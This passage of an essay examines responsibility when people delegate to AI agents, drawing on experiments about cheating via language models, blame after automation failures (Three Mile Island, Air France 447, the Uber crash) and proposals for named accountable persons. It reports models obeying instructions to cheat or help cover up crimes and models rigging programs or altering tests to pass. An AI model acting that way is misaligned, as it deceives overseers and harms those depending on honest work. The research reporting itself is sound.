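Being able to choose whether to delegate still affects the total amount of cheating. If those who kept the task were as honest as the people who reported in person in Study 1, about 55 per cent of everyone offered the dial would have been honest, compared with 15 per cent when they had to use it. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people do the task themselves by default, and in their later studies 74 per cent said they would prefer to do so in future. Staff at the booking company don't have this choice, because their manager told them to use the agent.

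### Requests in ordinary language

Engineers instruct today's AI agents in writing rather than with a dial. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions telling both a chatbot and another person how to report their die rolls. About 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating by the writers' own account, and 40 per cent by the judgement of independent readers. Both figures are far below the 85 per cent or so who cheated with the dial, although a written request can be just as vague. Having to put the request into words may restrain people, or the dial may have made profit seem a legitimate choice. Either way, 25 to 40 per cent is a better guide to written requests than 85 per cent.

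There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the other person. Study 4 repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people whose answers the researchers kept wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small.

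This limits the argument about restraint. People cheat more through a machine than they do in person, but managers already delegate to subordinates. A manager who switches from asking the administrator to asking an agent may not ask for anything much worse than before.

### Whether the agent does as it is told

A larger difference appeared in how people and a machine responded to the instructions. For the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions, and paid them up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. They gave the same instructions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, the people complied in 42 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 93 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers gave the people instructions written for a machine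 and gave GPT-4 instructions written for a person.

The gap was similar in the tax task, where 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of machine agents obeyed an instruction to declare no income. But people were no more likely than machines to be fully honest. In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, 35 per cent of each group declared everything. Most of the remaining people declared part of the income, cheating less than they had been told to, which the machines rarely did.

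Even partial resistance could matter at the booking company, where an administrator told to destroy the records might stall or delete only some of them. But the human agents in these experiments were strangers with at most a dollar to lose. An administrator who depends on the manager for her job might comply more often than they did, or less often if she could go to prison for it.

The team also added warnings, usually called guardrails, to the models' instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. Another described misreporting in the task as dishonest, and the strictest forbade it "under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's request.

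Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating at dice, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. The strict prohibition at the end of the request worked best, and was the only warning that made the three newer models mostly honest at dice. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest. Someone who wants to cheat will not add a prohibition to their own request, but a company could add one automatically. The company would have to foresee what to forbid, which is hard when an agent might do many different things to a database.

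### Newer models

These compliance rates come from older models, released in 2023 and 2024, which the guardrail tests used in January 2025. No direct replication with newer models has been found, but related experiments suggest that compliance now varies widely between models.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave seven recent models programming tasks in which they could pass every test only by rigging their programs or altering the tests. In one task, the instructions described the normal rule for leap years, but a test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. In Ozer's earlier study, which used the same tasks and models, two models never cheated and one cheated every time. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so this shows how they respond to pressure to succeed, not whether they obey a dishonest request. In that earlier study, telling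 the models that an auditor would review their file changes had only a weak effect on cheating, whereas an employee would probably take such a warning more seriously.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) comes closer to the manager's plan. It tested 16 models that had instructions to protect a company's profits, even by helping to cover up crimes. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The other four resisted, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had gone along with almost every request to cheat at dice. A model's willingness to cheat for a few cents is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will help with a serious crime.

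Wording still affects newer models. According to *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine AI agents, telling an agent not to cheat can greatly reduce cheating but does not reliably prevent it. In a chess test, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence to require the agent to demonstrate its ability rather than beat the best chess programs. An engineer who sets a demanding goal may therefore make an agent more likely to cut corners, without wanting it to do anything wrong.

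Differences between models offer less protection against a dishonest manager, because he may be able to choose the model. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Whether delegators escape punishment

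Nobody in those experiments judged the people who gave the instructions. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people punish someone less when a machine did the harm. In 2019, 149 participants at a German university each tried to solve ten visual puzzles in five minutes. They then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a bonus for another participant. For some the agent was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers, and the other participant got the bonus only if that answer was correct.

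The participant whose bonus was at stake could reward or punish the person who had made the choice by adding up to 4 euros to that person's pay or taking up to 4 euros away. Before learning what had happened, participants set a separate amount for each combination of delegating or not and success or failure. The averages below are in experimental units worth 10 euro cents each.

| Outcome and type of agent available | Reward for using own work | Reward for delegating | Difference |
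|---|---|---|---|
| Success, human agent | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Success, machine agent | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |
| Failure, human agent | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Failure, machine agent | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

On average, people gave a reward even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward. Those who had delegated to a machine that failed got about 44 cents more than those who had failed by themselves. Those who had delegated to a person who failed got about 10 cents more. Of the four differences, only the 44-cent one was statistically significant (p = 0.041).

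Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people avoid punishment, but their evidence for this is thin. They compared delegating to a machine with doing the work oneself, and did the same for delegating to a person, but they report no direct test of whether the machine's effect was larger. It might not have been. In a rough calculation from their published figures, the two effects differ by about 3.5 units, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. People also gave somewhat more to those who delegated to a machine that succeeded, so they may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

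Participants did not seem to delegate to the machine to avoid blame either. 41 of 73 delegated when the agent was a machine and 35 of 76 when it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who thought they had done badly at the puzzles were more likely to delegate, and doubting their own performance was a good reason to. But each participant chose only once, so they had no opportunity to learn that people might be more lenient about a machine's mistakes. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) notes that little is known about AI's role in decisions to punish.

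### What this means for infrastructure

The results from Köbis and colleagues apply most directly to the manager who wants the records gone. They suggest that he will find it easier to ask for "more free space" than to name the files he wants deleted, and that some agents will carry out a request that an administrator might resist. Neither effect depends on punishment. The researchers did not fine anyone for cheating, however the participants gave their instructions. Some participants may have worried about being caught, since the researchers knew the rolls shown on the screen, and the working paper lists a question about fear of punishment. But any such threat stayed the same while the experiments varied how participants gave instructions.

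These experiments therefore support a different argument from the one based on fear of punishment. Delegating to a machine seems to weaken people's inhibitions even when there is no penalty to avoid. Someone could accept this and still doubt that avoiding punishment plays much part.

The experiments' implications are much less clear for the administrator who gave the agent too much power. She gained nothing from the clinics' loss and did not ask for it. She only had to leave a setting unchecked to be careless, and she may never have felt that she was doing anything wrong. If she felt no moral discomfort, a vague instruction could not have reduced it. Delegation might still make her careless in another way, for example if she assumes that the agent will check for itself, but a die-roll task cannot measure that.

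Feier and colleagues studied a situation closer to the manager's, because their delegators were trying to help and the harm came from a mistake. But the harm was a missed bonus, and the experiment ended once the participants had set the rewards. It does not show whether people who expect leniency take less care the next time. It also provides no realistic figure to replace the 40 per cent cut in her expected penalty that the earlier example assumed.

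### An experiment that could connect the two

A better test would put system administrators in charge of a simulated booking service holding the records of other participants, who would lose real money if the records disappeared. The administrators would have to free disk space before a deadline, and the live database and an old copy would have similar names. Half would type the commands themselves, and half would give an AI agent a goal. Within each half, some would face a large fine for losing live data and others a smaller one. The researchers would record who made a backup before deleting anything and which of the administrators using an agent restricted its permissions.

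The agent would have to make mistakes about as often as the administrators do. Otherwise the administrators might take less care with the agent simply because it was more reliable. Feier and colleagues matched their algorithm's error rate to their participants' for the same reason.

The invented percentages below show how the results could distinguish between the two explanations. In one column, the share of people who make a backup depends only on the size of the fine, and in the other it depends only on the distance from the act.

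| Who deletes the files, and the fine | Backups if only the fine matters | Backups if only distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, large fine | 80% | 80% |
| Administrator, small fine | 60% | 80% |
| Agent, large fine | 80% | 60% |
| Agent, small fine | 60% | 60% |

If agents do shield people from punishment, a company that starts using them moves from the top row to the bottom one. Both explanations predict the same drop in care after that move, so watching real companies would not show which is right, but the two middle rows would.

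In a second version, the people who lost their records could set the fine over several rounds. This would test whether they are more lenient when an agent deleted the records, and whether the administrators notice the leniency and become careless.

The booking company's best response depends on why people take less care. If they do so because the fine is smaller, restoring the full fine should make them more careful, though it might also lead staff to hide their mistakes. If they do so simply because the agent does the deleting, a heavier fine may not help much, and the company would do better to make the engineer write down which files the agent may delete.

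## Operators blamed for failures they could not control

Feier and colleagues found some signs that people are lenient toward a person who delegates a task to a machine that then fails. After real accidents, newspapers and prosecutors have often been harsh toward a different person, the operator nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the human.

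The comparison depends on a mismatch between control and responsibility. Automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and software, while responsibility tends to stay with the human operator. Elish's example is an American rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Autopilots now control airliners for far more of a flight than pilots do, but the pilot in command is still responsible for the whole flight.

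Elish means more by "moral crumple zone" than scapegoating, because one can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, through the way rules divide a system into parts. For example, regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of software and count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it gives that much time but hands over in the middle of an emergency, and the pilot cannot cope, the software has met its standard and only the pilot has failed under the rules.

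The booking company could create the same situation if its procedures counted the agent as working properly whenever it logged its actions. Any deletion that got through would then be the fault of the colleague on call, whose job was to read the log, no matter how fast the lines went past.

### Three Mile Island

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania used two loops of water. The first carried heat out of the reactor core, and water in the second absorbed that heat and became steam that drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow in the second loop. The automatic controls shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as they were designed to do.

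A relief valve then opened to let out pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position.

The operators also had no instrument that directly measured the cooling water. They had to infer the amount from a separate tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

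Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points to the managers, who had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with the clogged pipe, although it had been causing trouble for weeks. They had also saved time and money by having workers cut corners when testing valves.

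The operators did control the pumps, since they switched them off, but the instruments they relied on misled them about what was happening. If people deserve blame only for what they knew or could reasonably have known, these operators deserved very little.

### Air France Flight 447

In June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight, the computers on this type of aircraft override any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. This protection relies on airspeed readings from sensors called Pitot tubes. Ice blocked the tubes, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had primary control and the computers no longer prevented stalls.

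Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit raised it instead, and the aircraft's design made the mistake harder to discover. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air eventually reached 41 degrees, so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The control sticks gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

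France's accident investigators blamed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and reactions. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN report that Elish quotes explained only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. This plane still had the old tubes.

It is harder to say in this case that the operators had no control. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she argues that automation had made the right response less likely, partly because the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching Airbus systems instead of flying by hand. If she is right, the airline and the manufacturer share responsibility with the pilots.

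Elish's evidence about blame comes largely from headlines and from two accidents that she picked because they fit her argument. She also gives a counterexample, in which reporters blamed the computer. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, a software fault made the machine deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would give another.

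Elish explains the difference partly by timing. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction other than patients' pain, and the machine had clearly failed to do what its designers intended. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident is sudden and public, when they could see that something was wrong, and when the automation followed its design, though three accidents are too few to establish the pattern. An outage caused by an agent that used a valid credential while an engineer watched would fit it well.

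### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The most detailed case of an operator facing punishment for an automated system's failure is the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which Kraaijeveld used as an example of misdirected revenge. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with the company's own experimental software, was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

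The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
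| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
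| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left, at 39 miles per hour |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber did train its drivers to expect such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

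### Uber's choice about emergency braking

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay deliberately because they were worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. When the software detected an emergency, it held back for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this second began.

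After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so within its own limits could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert.

The software was not allowed to brake as hard as the car could. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency, and full braking on that road could have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

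Volvo had also built its own collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

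### What the driver did

About 15 minutes before setting off, the driver took a phone out of her backpack and placed it low in the centre console. A television show streamed through her account with a video service throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

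The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet Uber provided for reporting problems. The tablet's records showed no such use. The camera did not capture her phone, so the NTSB inferred what she was watching from her gaze and the streaming records.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. In a test at the scene, a police officer could see a pedestrian in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, but a much shorter distance would have given a driver enough time to respond.

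### How investigators and prosecutors divided the responsibility

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their inattention, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

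The NTSB does not assign fault when it names a "probable cause", and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. But headline writers are likely to turn "probable cause" into "to blame", and people had begun blaming the driver long before the finding. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the driver.

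The criminal cases went the way he had suggested. In March 2019, the county prosecutor who reviewed the evidence announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB did not publish its findings about the company's safety culture until eight months later. In 2020, a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

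### Whether the driver deserved the blame

The case against the Uber operator is strong. Her job was to watch the road, and she had completed three weeks of training and 73 automated trips around that route. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and could dismiss drivers for it. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of the complacency people develop when automation rarely fails. Complacency might explain why someone's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for her putting on a television show before the drive started.

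In her defence, Uber had given her a job that people do badly. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automation for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Uber had also made the job harder by removing the second employee who sat in each car to record problems until the autumn of 2017. That employee could have noticed both Herzberg and the phone. Giving both jobs to one person allowed Uber to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Streetsblog USA reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the work would be for drivers.

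Uber also had reason to know that drivers were using their phones. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Others probably went unnoticed. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued that Uber's managers had become complacent too, removing the second person because the tests were going well.

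I think the driver deserved some blame but was still a moral crumple zone. She fits Elish's description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island do, because she could have seen Herzberg and stopped. But she had no say in whether the car would brake in an emergency or warn her, or whether anyone sat beside her. Her guilt does not reduce the guilt of the people who made those decisions, none of whom faced a criminal charge.

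The driver risked losing her job and breaking the law every time she looked at a screen, but neither risk deterred her. The danger probably seemed remote after so many uneventful trips. Uber's managers, by contrast, could make the tests safer by changing the cars and staffing. When the company resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car, had a camera system sound a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, kept Volvo's braking on, and removed the one-second delay. No one had been convicted when Uber made these changes, but they followed a death, a suspension by Arizona's governor and a great deal of bad publicity.

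### Experiments on who gets the blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show what drives blame, but experimenters can hold the accident constant and change only the operator's position. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments about an AI system that ranks hospital patients by urgency. In the scenario, the system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

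In the first experiment, 260 participants each read about a nurse who was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. They rated the nurse much the same whether she was in the loop or on it. Taking her out of the loop changed her ratings by more than 1.39 standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. It also changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73 standard deviations, but hardly changed the rating of the AI system. This suggests that blame shifted from the nurse to the people who had built and bought the system.

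These participants did not seem to care much about the difference between approving a decision and merely watching, though companies and regulators care about it a great deal. If the booking company moved the colleague on call from approving each deletion to watching a log, the colleague would lose some control but, on this evidence, could expect about as much blame.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the system's design. In the better version, the system responded to the considerations that the people involved would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. The design had small effects on ratings of the IT staff and the board, explaining about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation respectively. Learning that the system was badly designed made no detectable difference to how participants rated the nurse who operated it,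 which is the closest any of these experiments comes to Elish's idea.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found less evidence that blame concentrates on the operator. In their first study, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as a factory worker injured by a metal rod, that called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". Participants blamed the equipment 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale when it was called a robot. They blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both cases, with a difference of only 0.03 points. A second study, with 143 people, replicated the result for robots but did not measure blame of managers.

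In their third study, 282 people read about a military raid in which an officer orders a technical operator to deploy an armed robot. The robot opens fire in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl later dies. One group read about a more sophisticated robot than the other. The averages below are on the same seven-point scale.

| Who or what participants judged | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
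|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| The officer who ordered its use | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| The technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they did not blame either human detectably less. They also blamed the officer about as much as the operator. This is evidence against a general rule that the nearest person gets the blame, at least when a more senior person has given a direct order.

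Dawtry and Callan review several studies, including work by Li and colleagues and by McManus and Rutchick, in which people blamed a car's driver less and parties such as the manufacturer more when the car was automated. Pöllänen and colleagues found that people still blamed the user of an automated car more than the car itself. The review gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for these studies, so it cannot show how much less people blamed drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also moves some responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat.

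When an AI system only gives advice, the person who takes it may be blamed less for the decision. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, describes scenarios in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which someone makes a decision that looks racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. A human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility by about as much. The summary doesn't report sample sizes or the size of the effect.

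### Delegators and operators

These findings seem to conflict with the leniency that Feier and colleagues reported, but that may be because they concern different people. Feier's participants judged a delegator, who had chosen to hand over a task to an algorithm that nobody watched while it worked, whereas Elish writes about operators. In Tempe, Uber's managers were the delegators, since they put the car on the road and stood to gain from the tests, and the driver was the operator. Using a machine could therefore reduce the blame on delegators and increase the blame on operators in the same accident.

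The evidence only modestly supports the idea that operators are blamed for failures they could not control. The hospital experiments fit this idea, because a bad design did not reduce the blame on the nurse. The officer in the military study fits it poorly, because he delegated the task and people blamed him as much as the operator. The safety manager also fits it poorly, because people blamed the manager no less when a robot was involved. The car studies fit it worst, because automation reduced the blame on drivers and increased the blame on manufacturers.

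The experiments also used different measures. Feier's participants paid real money over a missed bonus, while the others rated responsibility for imaginary injuries and deaths. None of the experiments asked the same people to judge both a delegator and an operator, with and without a machine. Feier's evidence for leniency was also weak, so there may be little conflict to explain.

Delegators may be protected more by how institutions work than by public sympathy. Participants in these experiments were quite willing to blame an officer or a manufacturer. In Tempe, though, prosecutors had video of one woman looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. Uber contributed through many decisions that engineers and managers made over several years, and it is much harder to prove that any one of them was a crime. This is the problem of many hands again, and the person closest to the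 harm is the easiest to identify.

The distinction also fails when one person fills both roles. The booking company's engineer chose to give the task to the agent, and if he then watched it work, he was also its operator. None of these experiments shows whether people would treat him like Feier's delegators or like the driver in Tempe.

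## The proposal that a named person accept responsibility in advance

The Uber driver answered for the crash largely because she was in the car. A company that uses an AI agent could choose in advance who will answer for it, and could choose someone with real power over the agent. A *named person* is someone the company has recorded, before anything goes wrong, as answerable for what the agent does.

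The case for naming someone starts from the way agents get their powers:

1. An agent can change a live system only by using powers that people gave it, such as a credential.
2. Whoever arms the agent with those powers does so before any harm occurs, and can find out the worst that they permit.
3. Someone who knowingly gives an agent the power to do serious damage owes an explanation if it does that damage.
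4. So whenever an agent does damage within its powers, someone owes an explanation.

Accepting responsibility in advance avoids much of Matthias's problem, because a person can know what a credential allows without predicting what the agent will do with it. Someone who lends a car to a friend who has been drinking can't predict the particular crash, but is still answerable for lending the car.

The first two steps have exceptions. An agent may find a password left in a file or exploit a software fault, and so gain a power that nobody meant to give it. Several people can also share in arming an agent. At the booking company, the administrator issued the credential, but a software firm may have chosen its default permissions, and the manager told everyone to use the agent. If a name is recorded in advance, the clinics at least know whom to ask first.

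Some software engineers have reached a similar view from their own work. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) argues that agents can investigate a problem, write the code and test it, but an engineer must decide whether to put the result into service and be able to explain why it was safe. He suggests that each codebase include a record of the evidence behind each change and the person accountable for it. He offers no evidence that such records prevent failures.

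### Blank-check responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) developed the philosophical form of the proposal in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, a reply to Sparrow. They accept his reasons for excusing the machine and its programmers, but think he overlooked the possibility of a volunteer. A general or a president could accept the blame for whatever autonomous robots do in a war, even if nothing except that agreement connects her to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility because a publicly known person accepts the blame without knowing how much there will be.

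Champagne and Tonkens compare the agreement to language. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers agree that it does, and nobody could discover the connection by examining a chair. People can create a connection between an officer and a robot's acts in the same way. Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating also works like this, but they think the officer's consent distinguishes their proposal, since a scapegoat has no choice.

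The officer's consent has to be informed and free. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. Lower-ranking soldiers could also formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots. In return for the risk, the officer gets the prestige of her position, and perhaps the praise when the robots behave well. Similarly, a ship's captain in the navy already takes the blame for her officers' conduct, even when nobody can trace it to anything she did, because that is part of the job.

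Naming someone would also restore some of the fear of punishment that machines may remove. An officer who will face punishment has a reason to check how the robots behave, and to keep them out of the war if she is unsure. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If none would, that is a good reason not to build the robots. The manager at the booking company could ask the administrator the same question before the agent can delete anything.

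However, the proposal is about robots that choose their own goals. Champagne and Tonkens say that the less autonomous military robots of their time left no gap in responsibility, because people could answer for having programmed them or switched them on. The booking company's agent is closer to those robots, since the engineer gave it its goal. The administrator may therefore owe an explanation for the credential whether or not she signed anything.

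### Whether a promise can create blame

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreeing to take the blame. Suppose the administrator signs a statement accepting the blame for anything the agent does. She tests the agent thoroughly, but it later deletes the clinics' database because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Blaming her implies that she did something wrong, and she did not. Her signature cannot change that, just as nobody comes to deserve hatred by announcing that they deserve it. If she had skipped the tests, the clinics could blame her for that even without the signature.

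Champagne and Tonkens expected an objection of this sort. They reply by rejecting what they see as their critics' assumption that a person must have some causal link to an act to be responsible for it. But Kiener's objection is about fault. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death but does not deserve blame.

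Kiener extends the argument to punishment, citing Duff's point that a conviction condemns the offender. But some offences need no proof of fault, so perhaps a commander could accept this strict liability in advance. Kiener gives three reasons against it. Strict liability offences usually concern less serious matters, whereas a robot might commit a war crime. They usually place the burden on those who gain most from a dangerous activity, and a commander is not the main beneficiary of a war. Most also carry little stigma, unlike killing people who have surrendered.

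These objections would be weaker if the commander could freely choose whether to accept responsibility, but Champagne and Tonkens make acceptance a condition of her job. She chooses once, before she can know what the robots will do. Letting her choose again each time would be fairer, but Kiener points out that she could then refuse, leaving nobody liable.

This last difficulty seems smaller than Kiener suggests. If the commander refuses and the robots stay in storage, they cause no harm for anyone to answer for. Her refusal leaves a responsibility gap only if the army uses the robots anyway. A company could avoid the problem with a rule that no agent runs until someone has willingly accepted responsibility for it.

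His main argument still holds, but a promise can create a duty to repair the damage, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan and agrees to cover a debt that she did nothing to cause. A promise can also give people grounds for blame if, for example, the administrator promises to test every change to the agent's permissions and then does not bother. Neither kind of promise makes her blameworthy for a failure that she took every reasonable step to prevent. A promise to repair the damage is also worth little unless the company backs it, because few administrators could pay for a week of a city's lost appointments.

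### Accepting a duty to explain

Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable, in roughly Duff's sense, which is a lighter burden than blame. They must explain what happened and may also have to apologise, check on the victims and take precautions against a repeat. They can accept these duties before or after the harm.

Kiener's argument draws on the philosopher David Owens's account of promises. If you promise to help me move house, I can hold you to it or let you off, and Owens thinks promises bind people because this kind of control over what others owe us is valuable. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. A patient whose operation disappeared from the clinics' calendar would want to know what happened. She would also want somebody to owe her that explanation, so that her loss isn't treated only as an insurance claim, and she would want to decide for herself whether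 to let that person off.

Kiener argues that the patients' need for an explanation, however strong, does not show that someone already owes them one, because wanting someone to have a duty does not create it. A man may wish his neighbour were obliged to paint his house, but that wish does not oblige the neighbour to do it. Even where a duty already exists, a volunteer makes it more definite and gives the patients a particular person to talk to.

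Only people who helped develop or use the AI system can volunteer in this way. If a stranger offered to answer for the deleted database, the patients might find the offer insulting or suspect an attempt to protect someone else. Kiener suggests looking at how close a person's conduct was to the harm and how important that conduct was. At the booking company, the engineer acted closest to the deletion, but the administrator's credential arguably mattered more.

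Kiener accepts that volunteers may not come forward. He thinks staying silent can be wrong when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully answer for it. He also thinks an employer may make answerability a condition of certain jobs, which would be fairer than making blame a condition.

In practice, explaining damage can be hard to separate from being punished for it. An administrator who explains herself to the clinics may be giving their lawyers evidence. But companies can ask for explanations without punishing the people who give them, as Google does in its blameless reviews, and a named person could have the job of leading such a review. That would avoid some of the harm that fear of punishment does to honest reporting, but it would also give up much of the deterrence that Champagne and Tonkens hoped for.

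### Whether there is a gap to fill

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap for this proposal to fill. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as two cases. If we can trace the harm to a human, we can hold that human responsible, and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take it. More controversially, Tigard suggests that people might attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

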